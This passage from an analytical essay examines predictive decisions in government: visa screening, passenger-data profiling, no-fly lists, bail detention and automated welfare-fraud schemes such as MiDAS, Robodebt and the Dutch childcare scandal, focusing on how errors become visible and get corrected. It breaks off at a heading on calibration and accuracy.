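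In 2017, under the Extreme Vetting Initiative, ICE asked technology companies for software that would search public information, including social media, and predict which visa applicants and visitors intended to commit crimes or terrorism. The software was also meant to predict who would become a "positively contributing member of society", a phrase from an executive order that President Trump had signed that January. In November, 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote to DHS asking it to abandon the plan. They argued that no computational method could reliably or objectively assess the traits ICE wanted to measure. They said a model would have to rely on proxies and, because terrorism is so rare, would flag very large numbers of harmless people.

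In May 2018 ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement after finding no software that could do the job, and decided to pay for human analysts instead. But analysts who guess at terrorist intent from an applicant's posts get no more feedback than a model would, and "positively contributing" is just as poorly defined for them.

The experts' argument would be weaker against a tool that predicted overstays, since officials know whether most admitted visitors left on time. Current language models can read a visa applicant's entire public history in several languages, which the software of 2017 could not, but agencies still have almost no recorded cases of terrorism by visa holders to check the models' inferences against.

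### The American bar on reviewing a refusal

Courts could in principle compensate for some of this by reviewing individual refusals, but U.S. courts mostly decline to do so under the doctrine of consular nonreviewability. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) illustrates the doctrine.

Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, married Luis Asencio-Cordero, a Salvadoran, in 2010. He had entered the United States unlawfully, so he had to apply for his immigrant visa from El Salvador. In December 2015, after several interviews, a consular officer refused him under a provision that excludes anyone the officer has "reasonable ground to believe" is coming to engage in unlawful activity. The officer cited the provision but gave no details. Consular officers must normally tell applicants which provision they relied on, but the statute exempts refusals on certain grounds related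 to crime and security, including this one.

The couple guessed that the officer had taken the husband's tattoos as a sign that he belonged to MS-13, a criminal gang. They denied that he was a member and sent the State Department evidence that the tattoos were innocent. The consul replied that consular supervisors and two offices in Washington had also reviewed the case and found no reason to change the result. A government lawyer confirmed the basis for the finding only after the couple sued, saying in a sworn statement that it rested on the interview, a criminal review and the tattoos. The trial judge also saw confidential police information that identified the husband as a member of MS-13.

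Asencio-Cordero could not sue for himself, because a foreigner abroad has no constitutional right to enter. The Court had previously assumed a narrow exception for refusals that burden an American's constitutional rights. In such cases, judges ask only whether the government gave a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" and don't examine the basis for it. Muñoz relied on this exception, but four justices joined Justice Barrett in holding that it did not apply, because a citizen has no fundamental right to have a foreign spouse admitted. Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result, and three justices dissented.

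The decision involved no algorithm, yet it was opaque to the couple for years. If a model had scored the tattoos, the law would not have required the officer to say so. The officials who reviewed the case internally could ask whether the evidence suggested gang membership, but they could not observe whether Asencio-Cordero would have broken the law in the United States.

The bar applies to delays as well as final refusals. In *Nikkho v. Rubio*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an American sued because an embassy had refused his wife's visa after an interview in May 2025 and put her case into "administrative processing", where it stayed without substantive news. The judge dismissed the suit, partly because of the doctrine. Some plaintiffs do better. In October 2026 a federal appeals panel declined to suspend an order that helped the families of seven Afghans who had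 fought alongside the US military, although the State Department had invoked the doctrine there too (Foretek, 2026, *4th Circ. Upholds Order For US To Admit Afghan Families*).

### How other countries review refusals

Under the EU's Visa Code, a consulate that refuses a short-stay visa must give its grounds on a standard form, and the applicant can appeal in the country that refused. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the appeal must at some stage reach a court. In 2020 it added that when one country refuses a visa because another has objected, the refusing country must tell the applicant which country objected and on what kind of ground.

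Canada lets refused applicants ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge a decision. The court considers whether the decision was reasonable in light of the officer's reasons and the file. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian who had been refused a work permit complained about the department's processing software. The judge held that the test was reasonableness, whether or not artificial intelligence had played a part. This approach keeps officers responsible for their reasons and gives applicants much more recourse than they have at an American consulate. But it also means that a flag can influence which files an officer doubts without ever coming before the court, as long as the written reasons make sense on their own.

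People refused permission to visit the UK can ask a court for judicial review, which is expensive and examines whether the decision was lawful. Applicants with a human-rights claim, typically based on close family ties, can appeal to a tribunal.

So the American rule is unusually strict. Courts elsewhere also can't find out whether a refused visitor would have gone home, but they require the officer to give written reasons that a lawyer can challenge.

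### A group prediction that courts did review

In January 2026 the US State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas, which allow permanent residence, to citizens of 75 countries, on the ground that they were at high risk of relying on public benefits. This prediction needed no software, because it was based only on nationality and was the same for every citizen of a listed country. By the time the pause began on 21 January, more than 280,000 people affected by it had already applied, according to KJZZ's *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad* (2026).

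Officers still interviewed applicants and judged whether each was likely to become a "public charge", the legal term for someone dependent on the state. Even if they concluded that an applicant would be self-sufficient and met every other requirement, their instructions required a refusal. The department thus told officers to follow a cruder group prediction over their own assessment of the applicant.

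On 21 August 2026 Judge Jeannette Vargas, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, struck down the State Department's suspension of immigrant visas for 75 countries in *Catholic Legal Immigration Network v. Rubio*. *Federal Court Vacates State Department’s 75-Country Immigrant Visa Suspension* (Mehta and Chowdhary, 2026) covers the ruling claim by claim. Vargas rejected the government's argument that consular nonreviewability protected the suspension, because the plaintiffs were challenging a department-wide policy, not one officer's decision about one applicant. Judge Tanya Chutkan had made the same distinction in June in a case about Iranian applicants, described in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Green Card Seekers’ Travel Ban Suit Survives Dismissal* (2026).

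Vargas then found three main faults with the pause. A 1965 law forbids discrimination by nationality in issuing immigrant visas. Officers may refuse a visa only on a ground that the law provides, and being Colombian or Nigerian is not one. Congress gave consular officers the power to decide each visa application, so the Secretary of State could not settle the results in advance. Vargas rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the pause broke the public-charge provision itself, because officers were still making individual assessments. Vargas also rejected their argument that the department should have consulted the public first.

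The department has appealed. On 19 October the federal appeals court in New York declined to reinstate the pause during the appeal, but temporarily suspended the part of the order that set aside individual refusals, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Appeals Court Keeps 75-Country Visa Pause Vacated* (2026). A three-judge panel will rule on the government's request for a longer suspension. A separate security-based restriction on 39 countries remains in force because it rests on the president's power over entry, which the 1965 law doesn't cover.

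The ruling also gives rare figures on reconsidered refusals. The department estimated that about 43,000 applications carried a refusal under the pause. Between 21 August and 30 September, officers decided about 706 of these again and approved about 318, or 45 per cent. In a large share of these cases, then, an officer who looked at the individual disagreed with the forecast about the group. But 45 per cent is not the policy's error rate. The 706 cases are under 2 per cent of the total and were not chosen at random, some had other grounds for refusal all along, and the officers deciding them again were working during a new campaign to detect future benefit claimants. An approval is also a prediction, and whether it was right will depend on how the 318 applicants get on in the United States, which someone could record.

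A court ruling against a visa policy may not get a family its visas. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department pauses visa applications for nationals of 75 countries* (2026) records that, days after the ruling, the State Department postponed immigrant visa interviews around the world to train officers in spotting likely public charges. KJZZ reports that the Colombian wife of Dustin Hoffman, a US Army veteran, was still waiting in Argentina in late October with their daughter and her son while officials asked for more proof of income. Lawyers for immigrants accuse the government of deliberate delay, while the department says its reviews are continuing. If an officer now refuses Hoffman's wife after an individual assessment, the old bar on review applies again.

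The case suggests that if a government told consular officers to refuse everyone above some risk score, a court could examine the score as a policy, and the objection about taking the decision away from officers would apply directly. But Vargas found the pause reviewable because it was mandatory and had definite legal effects. A score that merely appears on an officer's screen, with a reminder that the officer is free to disagree, is much harder to challenge. Plaintiffs would have to show that the advice worked as an instruction, probably without access to the model. The plaintiffs in this case could also easily prove discrimination by nationality, because the department had published the list of countries. A model can produce a similar result using language, place of birth and travel history, without the government publishing any such list.

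### Passenger data before the flight

The EU has the most developed law on automated screening of travellers, thanks to a challenge by a Belgian human-rights group. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send national police units the booking data of every passenger who flies into or out of the EU, including names, routes, contact details and means of payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, explains that software first compares the data with police databases or with "pre-determined criteria", patterns that the authorities regard as typical of terrorists or serious criminals. An official then examines each match by hand before passing it to the police, customs or another authority.

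The judges had figures on how often the automated first step produces wrong matches. The European Commission's review of the directive, accompanied by the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), found that in 2019 software matched 0.59 per cent of passengers and officials passed on 0.11 per cent after checking the matches by hand. The Court concluded that at least five out of every six matches across 2018 and 2019 were wrong.

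Those errors are visible only in a limited sense. Booking data are unverified, so a traveller may match a wanted person because of a shared name or a typing mistake, and an official can often sort that out in minutes by checking a second record. When the match comes from a behavioural pattern, the official has no such record. Dropping the match means that another person found the pattern unpersuasive, which doesn't establish whether the traveller had done anything. The five-in-six figure also doesn't measure how many of the passengers whose matches officials forwarded had done anything, or how many criminals the software missed.

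The Court upheld the directive but narrowed it considerably. It accepted that screening must cover all passengers on flights to and from the EU, because the aim is to find people whom nobody suspects yet. A country may screen all its flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited time and subject to review by a court or independent body. Screening may target only serious offences that have some link with air travel.

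The Court held that requiring criteria to be fixed in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It gave opacity as one reason, because if nobody can work out why a program produced a match, the official can't check the match properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, treats this passage as more important than the limits on offences.

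The scope of the prohibition is uncertain. A model that engineers train once, inspect and freeze doesn't modify itself, so a literal reading might allow it. A 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as permitting machine learning only under very strict conditions. The Court's reason seems to go further than its wording, because a frozen neural network is as hard to explain as one that keeps learning. If the concern is that passengers can't contest a match, freezing the model doesn't help them.

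The Court also required that criteria be non-discriminatory and take account of facts both for and against a passenger, and that officials prefer the result of the manual check where it conflicts with the software. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Another article on Verfassungsblog infers that the authorities would have to notify people about verified matches, which most national laws don't expressly require. It also points out that the Court never said how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. The Court evidently accepted five wrong matches out of six, provided that a person catches them before anybody questions the traveller.

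### The No-Fly List and predictions nobody validated

The No-Fly List gives passengers no such second step before the airport. US agencies nominate people, and an FBI-run centre accepts a nomination if there is reasonable suspicion that the person meets one of several criteria. One criterion covers people who pose a threat of committing a violent act of terrorism and are "operationally capable" of it. The list held about 81,000 people in 2016, fewer than 1,000 of them American citizens or permanent residents. Human analysts make these predictions from intelligence, so the dispute is about opacity and validation and has little to do with machine learning.

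Thirteen Americans sued in 2010 after airlines refused to carry them. At the time, the government would neither confirm nor deny that a person was on the No Fly List. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that this violated due process, and the government then told seven of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list. Since the government changed its procedure in 2015, Americans who can't board learn whether they are listed and can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, which the government may shorten or withhold on security grounds. They can reply in writing but can't question witnesses.

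Four men who remained on the list continued the case as *Kashem v. Barr*. Their experts, including Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued that the government was predicting extremely rare behaviour and had never tested its predictions. Because so few suspects were terrorists, they said, even a good method would mostly list harmless people, and there was no evidence that this method was good. The government answered that its officials were judging individuals from specific intelligence, not running a statistical model, and that courts should defer to them.

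In October 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the government, letting the predictions stand without requiring any validation. It held that the criteria weren't too vague as applied to these four men, because an ordinary person would realise that the conduct the government alleged could lead to suspicion. It also held that the procedures were adequate in their cases, given the weight of national security, and that the men had to bring their claim that the listings were wrong in substance as a direct petition to an appeals court.

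The government has a point when it distinguishes intelligence from profiling. Evidence that a man travelled abroad to train with an armed group could have a likelihood ratio far above that of any screening score, as the wiretaps did in *Salerno*. Such evidence gives reason to expect that some listings are well founded, but it doesn't supply an error rate for the list, and counting errors across such different cases would be difficult. Agencies could at least have studied people who flew for years after being removed from the list. That group would be biased towards the harmless, since officials remove the people who worry them least, but the result would have been better than nothing.

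Removing someone from the No Fly List isn't an admission of error either. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned in 2010 that he was on it, and has alleged that FBI agents offered to help get him off if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 without explanation and argued that his lawsuit was therefore moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct. By then, no court had decided whether the original prediction was justified.

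In Canada, a person on the no-fly list can appeal to a Federal Court judge, who may see secret evidence that the person can't.

### AI in entry screening in late 2026

According to the official descriptions of all these systems, software may approve a traveller by itself but generally refers a possible refusal to a person.

ETIAS, which the EU scheduled to begin in the last quarter of 2026, follows this pattern by law. The system checks each application against databases, a watchlist and "screening rules". The regulation defines these rules as a profiling algorithm that compares applicants with risk indicators made up of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation. Otherwise, officials verify the match and a national office examines the case. That office may not refuse an application automatically because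 of a risk indicator. A refused applicant receives the grounds and can appeal. The screening rules resemble the pre-determined criteria in the passenger-data case, so the limit on self-learning systems probably also applies to them, though the Court hasn't ruled on ETIAS.

Most visitors to the UK who do not need a visa must get an electronic travel authorisation before departure, and since February 2026 carriers have had to turn away those without one. According to Home Office guidance, most people who apply through its app get an automatic decision within minutes, and a small number need further review. Refused applicants cannot appeal but can apply for a visa. The UK also screens airline bookings. Under its trade agreement with the EU, it may process data even on passengers who only change planes at British airports, according to *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer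 hits* (2021).

Canada's immigration department automates approvals but not refusals. The country's border agency has gone further, testing a model called the Traveller Compliance Indicator at land crossings. According to the agency's published impact assessment, the model is trained on past crossings and helps officers decide whom to send for a second inspection. Officers learn fairly soon whether an inspection found anything, so mistaken referrals are much easier to count than mistaken visa refusals.

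American agencies use the widest range of tools and publish the least about how they work. Border officers use software to match travellers' faces with passport photographs, and the Automated Targeting System still flags passengers for attention. The State Department has also returned to screening social media. In March 2025 Axios reported that it was using AI to review foreign students' accounts and find apparent supporters of Hamas, whose visas it could then cancel. This involves a judgment about what a post means, so someone who reads the post can at least dispute a false positive, provided the student learns which post it was.

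DHS has been more forthcoming about a model that looks for suspicious patterns in vehicles' crossing histories. It credits the model with 240 seizures, and in one case officers found 75 kilograms of drugs in a flagged car. These predictions are among the easiest in this field to check, because officers search the cars. DHS must therefore also know how many flagged cars contained nothing, but it has publicised the seizures without that number.

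## Lasting harm and the means of correcting a mistake

When the US border model flags a car that carries nothing illegal, officers find out as soon as they search it, and the driver loses some time. The mistake is easy to see and soon over. These are separate properties, though Berman mentions them together when saying that a drug dog's false alert is "easily falsifiable" and does no lasting harm.

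Correcting a mistake often does not undo its harm, because whether a person recovers depends on what they lost and how soon they get it back. Police in Detroit realised within thirty hours that Robert Williams was the wrong man, but he had spent those hours in jail.

### What a correction requires

Even when a mistake can be discovered, someone still has to discover it, prove it and undo it. That requires notice of the decision, reasons for it, a forum for challenging it, a remedy and a fast process, and agencies have failed at each of these.

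Notice means that the person learns of the decision. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how state computer systems wrongly identified people as parents who owed child support. Some of them never heard about it, and courts entered default judgments against them.

A person who isn't given reasons for a decision can know that it is wrong without being able to identify the mistake. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the algorithm cut an amputee's hours of care because he had no "foot problems". Anyone who met the man could see the error, but officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. Giving reasons also depends on keeping records. Citron found that benefit systems in Colorado and Texas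 kept no audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct how the computer had reached a result.

A forum is a person or body that will listen and can change the decision. Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, which can defeat an appeal before it is heard. For defendants in jail, the forum may be inadequate or come late. The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for poor defendants, counted 41 US states with a right to bail and found that only nine had constitutional language ensuring hearings, counsel or time limits, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Pretrial detention*. Other states may provide these protections by statute, which a legislature can repeal more easily than a constitutional provision.

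A government can repay money it wrongly withheld, with interest if necessary, but it cannot give back missed care. In Arkansas, severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet, and extra visits the next year could not make up for that. Speed also matters because many losses are reversible at first but later become permanent. A family that misses one month's benefit can borrow, but after six months it may have lost its home.

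US law once came close to requiring all five at the outset. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to speak, confront the witnesses against them and bring their own lawyer. An impartial person must base the decision on evidence from the hearing and explain it. An agency that follows these steps catches many mistakes before they hurt anyone, but it also has to pay for many hearings.

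### The balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit on that approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and American courts still use the test from that case. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire from the state agency. After consulting his doctor and a psychiatrist, the agency wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had the evidence it needed. His payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterward, but he sued for the right to one beforehand.

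By six votes to two, the justices held that he wasn't entitled to it. They said that a court deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires must weigh three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost

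Eldridge's interest was in uninterrupted income, since he would receive full back pay if he won. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so the majority thought a typical claimant would need the money less than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* and could turn to other public aid. The risk of error seemed modest because the decision rested mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. Holding a hearing for everyone who asked would be expensive, and the majority warned that the money might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

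Lasting harm counts in this test as part of the private interest, and the majority's estimate of it was optimistic. The majority conceded that more than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing. Back pay covers the missing cheques, but it doesn't reverse a foreclosure like the one Justice Brennan described in his dissent. After Eldridge's payments stopped, his family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

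The risk of error was difficult to measure even though disability leaves plenty of evidence. The two sides gave reversal rates ranging from 3.3 per cent to 58.6 per cent, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Both figures can be accurate because they can count reversals against different totals. In a hypothetical case, if an agency stops 1,000 people's benefits, 57 of them go to a hearing and 33 win, then claimants win 58 per cent of hearings and the agency reverses 3.3 per cent of its decisions. Neither rate measures how often the agency was wrong, because some of the 943 people who never had a hearing were probably entitled to their benefits and gave up, while some of the 33 may have won because they submitted new medical evidence. The majority treated the rates as relevant but not controlling.

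For bail or a visa, there isn't even a disputed range, because successful appeals reveal mistakes of law and fact but not wrong predictions. The test still requires a judge to consider the risk of error, so for hidden-error decisions the judge has to guess. A government that has never looked for its mistakes can then argue that no one has shown the risk to be high. The four men on the No-Fly List faced roughly that difficulty in *Kashem v. Barr*.

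Citron identifies another weakness, which affects visible errors too. The test compares the cost of a safeguard with its value to a typical claimant, but one fault in a program can harm everybody it processes. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to work out how a benefits system calculates entitlement, and a claimant stands to lose $3,000. The expense looks excessive for one hearing. But if the same fault has cut off 10,000 such claimants, $30 million is at stake and a single examination would serve them all. A court that hears one claimant at a time may never compare the expense with that total. Citron therefore proposes that agencies put more effort into inspecting their systems, because hearings alone are not enough.

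Procedural safeguards also have drawbacks. Engstrom cites progressive scholars who argue that well-meant procedures can drain an agency's energy, and that wealthy litigants exploit them more readily than poor ones. That is a better argument against adding hearings than against testing a program once before it affects thousands of people.

### What detention costs the person detained

The best evidence on lasting harm comes from bail cases, because researchers have followed large numbers of defendants after the decision. Detained people do worse than released people, but that alone is weak evidence that detention harms them, because judges detain people who face more serious charges. The studies differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

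Most studies of pretrial detention compare defendants with similar charges and records. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) summarises a systematic review by St. Louis, who screened 13,745 studies and pooled 143 results from the 57 that qualified. All 57 used American data from after 1990 and controlled for the offence and the defendant's criminal history. Detention raised the odds of conviction by 102 per cent, of a guilty plea by 104 per cent, of a jail or prison sentence by 236 per cent and of a longer sentence by 29 per cent. It cut the odds of dismissal by 39 per cent. The effect on whether prosecutors reduced the charges was not statistically significant.

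These percentages measure changes in odds, so most readers would take the change to be larger than it is. If 40 per cent of released defendants are convicted, raising the odds by 102 per cent brings the share to about 57 per cent, which is still a big difference. Some of it may come from things the studies couldn't control for, such as the strength of the evidence, because judges may be more inclined to detain when the case is strong.

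Comparing strict and lenient judges, a method researchers also used to test bail predictions, avoids this problem because chance largely determines which judge a defendant sees. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang applied it to more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. According to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), release lowered the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mostly because it lowered the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 points. A person in jail on a minor charge may be able to go home by pleading guilty but has to stay in jail to contest the charge.

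The method assumes that the judge affects the verdict only through detention and that a strict judge would detain everyone whom a lenient one would. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) tested these assumptions on Philadelphia court records and rejected the design for some types of offence but not others, so the 14-point estimate may be too high or too low for particular charges. The direction of the effect is better supported, because the studies that simply control for charge and record also find it.

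Houston provides a cruder check. Harris County stopped requiring cash bail for most minor offences in 2019, and the share of defendants in these cases who avoided jail before trial rose from under 40 per cent to about 90 per cent. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* reports that guilty pleas fell from 68 to 24 per cent of cases between 2015 and 2023, while dismissals rose from 31 to 74 per cent. We can't attribute the whole shift to bail reform, because a hurricane and a pandemic disrupted the courts in those years and prosecutors changed their policies.

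Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, use the Philadelphia and Miami estimates and find that detention also makes people nearly 10 percentage points less likely to hold a formal job. They calculate an average loss of $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life after only three days in jail. It would be unwise to rely on the exact amount, because they warn that the estimates are noisy and the sum is surprisingly large for a group whose average income was $4,524 a year. They also find that poverty rose by about 1.4 points in counties where detention rates rose by 10 points, though those counties may have been getting poorer for other reasons.

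The evidence on later crime is less settled. In *Locked up and awaiting trial*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025) studied three jail systems in two states. They compared how records changed after arrest for people held more than a week and people held a day or less. The longer stay raised the odds of a missed hearing or new arrest by roughly 50 per cent and the odds of conviction by 36 per cent. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, by contrast, found no net effect on crime, because jail prevented some offences before trial and seemed to cause others afterwards. These studies give little support to the idea that detaining borderline defendants makes the public safer in the long run. Dobbie and Yang's *The US Pretrial System* (2021) accepts that detention reduces missed hearings, but concludes that the reduction is too small to justify the economic damage.

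These losses fall on people whether or not the prediction about them was right. In Philadelphia and Miami, more than 40 per cent of the people whom judges detained were not convicted. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, people whom judges held at prosecutors' request spent an average of four months in jail, and 43 per cent of their cases were dismissed. A dismissal doesn't show that the person would have been harmless if released, because the judge predicted danger and the case concerned guilt. But a government can see a dismissal and act on it without deciding whether the prediction was right. Germany, for example, pays a daily sum to many people it held before trial and did not convict.

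A mistaken detention can also affect the next prediction. The Public Safety Assessment counts earlier convictions, so a defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail will have a higher score if arrested again. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that New York City publishes a lot about how well its pretrial tool predicts but not about how judges' decisions change with the score, and that the studies that compare judges contain nothing about scores. It is therefore unknown how much of the damage comes from the tools.

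### Three schemes with checkable errors

Visible errors are safe only if governments quickly correct mistakes wherever a record could expose them. Welfare payments are a good test, because payslips and invoices can usually show whether somebody received too much.

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it make fraud findings without human help. One method was to spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March. The system would count $500 a week in March as undeclared earnings. It then sent a questionnaire, often only to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work, and treated ten days' silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits,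 on top of repayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 85 per cent were wrong. Among another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, the error rate was about half as high but still very high, at 44 per cent. Mistakes went uncorrected mainly because people were not notified in time. Many first heard of the accusation when money was taken from them, after the thirty days for an appeal had passed.

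The agency stopped the computer-only findings in August 2015, four months after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. It refunded about $21 million. The state argued that it could not be liable for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2022. A $20 million settlement followed, by which time some people had gone bankrupt.

Australia made the same mistake with annual figures. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the welfare department took a person's yearly income from the tax office and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. The department in effect reversed the burden of proof by asking the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five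 or more years earlier, and it sent debt collectors if they couldn't.

A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$751 million of it. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income didn't fit the law, which required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight.

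Australians could appeal to a tribunal that hears welfare cases, and from early 2017 its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. But these decisions were unpublished and applied only to the case at hand. The department accepted each loss rather than file an appeal that would have produced a public ruling, and it kept sending the same letters to everyone else. Deanna Amato then took a case to the Federal Court with help from a legal-aid body, and only then, in November 2019, the government conceded that her debt was invalid. It stopped relying on averages that month and later promised refunds. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

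The Dutch scandal comes closest to opaque prediction. From 2013, the tax office, which pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International, the official who examined a high-scoring file got no explanation of why the model had picked it. When separate fraud teams suspected a childcare agency, they treated all its customers as suspects and stopped their payments. If parents had missed a signature or failed to pay a small share of the cost themselves, the office demanded the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros.

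Engstrom puts the number of wrongly accused families at 20,000, and the government has since accepted that about twice that many parents were victims. Parents could appeal, but the errors went uncorrected partly because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held until October 2019 that the law required full repayment. Parents also struggled to get their own files. The national ombudsman criticised the office in 2017, as did one of the office's own lawyers in an internal memo, but little changed until a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament pursued the matter persistently. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, and victims receive at least €30,000 each.

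Engstrom complains that critics of government AI keep citing MiDAS, a decade-old fiasco, and that more headline cases won't show how agencies ordinarily behave. That is a fair criticism, since three disasters can't establish how often agencies ignore visible errors, and agencies that fix their mistakes promptly don't make the news. But the disasters do refute the claim that visible errors get corrected on their own.

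The Australian and Michigan cases also show that some visible errors are seen only if someone looks for them. An officer who opens a suitcase can't avoid seeing that it contains only clothes, but a benefits office sees its mistake only if somebody fetches the payslips. In Australia and Michigan, that job fell to the accused. The agencies also had financial reasons not to look, since Michigan's agency collected the penalties and Australia's government had counted the expected recoveries as budget savings. Engstrom notes that individual challenges to benefit decisions do little to fix faults in the system behind them. In Australia, each person who won at the tribunal got rid of one debt, but the formula stayed in use.

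### Placing decisions by visibility and harm

Sorting decisions by whether a false positive comes to light and how long its harm lasts gives a grid with four cells.

| | Brief harm | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible error** | Bag search | Raid on the wrong home; benefit-fraud accusation |
| **Hidden error** | Extra airport screening | Bail; visa refusal |

A bag search belongs in the top left because the officer learns the answer at once and the traveller leaves a few minutes later. This placement depends on searches being spread among travellers. If the same faulty pattern flags a traveller on every trip, the harm is greater than a few minutes' delay, and the repetition may go unnoticed because each officer sees only one search that finds nothing.

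A raid on the wrong home is just as easy to recognise. In October 2017 FBI agents in suburban Atlanta followed a GPS device to the wrong house, broke in before dawn, set off a stun grenade and held Curtrina Martin and her partner at gunpoint while her seven-year-old son was inside. They discovered the mistake within minutes and apologised. In June 2025, more than seven years later, the Supreme Court sent the family's claim for damages back to a lower court, with the parties still arguing about whether the family could have a remedy. Money would help, but it would not undo the fright, and in some raids officers or residents have died.

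The benefit-fraud accusation is harder to place, because a letter that the agency withdraws after a fortnight does brief harm. The accusation is on the right because, in all three schemes, the government took money or stopped paying it before anybody had checked. The harm lasted until the error was corrected and often longer, as it did for Eldridge, who lost his home before his hearing.

Extra airport screening belongs in the bottom left only if the flag predicts that the passenger may attack somebody one day, which a clean search doesn't disprove. Each screening takes perhaps half an hour. As with bag searches, repeated screening matters, and it is more likely here because no search can clear the passenger.

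Bail belongs in the bottom right because mistaken detentions stay hidden and the Philadelphia and Miami estimates suggest that even three days of detention can cause a person to lose a job. A defendant mistakenly detained for one night might fit better on the left, but few bail appeals finish that quickly.

The harm from a wrong visa refusal varies more. A tourist may go the next summer instead, and the harm is then similar to that of extra screening. A student can lose a place, and a spouse can lose years of family life, as Muñoz and her husband did. Those losses put the decision on the right, and the limits on review, which are strictest in the United States, make it less likely that a correction will shorten them. An agency placing its own visa decisions has to distinguish among types of applicants rather than treat all visas alike.

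Somebody has to know that a decision was wrong before it can be corrected as a mistake. A person affected by a hidden error may still get out early or receive a visa on the next attempt, but for some other reason. Visibility alone isn't enough, as the right-hand side of the top row shows. The agents in Atlanta knew everything within minutes, and Michigan had the wage records all along.

An agency can sometimes reduce the lasting harm of a mistake by waiting. If it keeps paying benefits and collects nothing until it has heard the claimant, most people falsely accused of fraud will suffer little more than an unpleasant letter, though the agency will lose some money to people who were cheating. Eldridge asked for much the same in Mathews v. Eldridge, and the Supreme Court refused. A court can't wait in this way when it decides bail, because waiting until somebody has tested the prediction means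 releasing the defendant.

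## Whether tested accuracy can stand in for reasons

A benefits agency that checks its model's flags against payslips can report how often they are right, even if nobody can say why the model picked a particular person. Some legal scholars think a good enough test record makes up for the missing explanation, at least when the model does better than the officials it replaces. Others think the government owes a reason to anyone it is about to search, jail or turn away, and that the model's accuracy on other people is not a reason.

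### What it means for a score to be calibrated

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome happens. When a calibrated bail score gives 100 defendants a 30 per cent chance of missing court, about 30 of them miss it. The table shows an invented county where this holds among the defendants whom judges released.

| Score | Defendants | Released | Released and missed court | Share of released who missed court |
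|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 30% | 150 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 60% | 250 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

A useful tool must be calibrated and must also rank people well by risk, which the AUC measures. Of the 350 people released, 80 missed court, so a tool that gave every one of them a score of 23 per cent would be calibrated, but a judge couldn't use it to tell who was riskier. Even a score that is calibrated and ranks people well doesn't show which 30 of the 100 will fail to appear.

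### The case for accuracy

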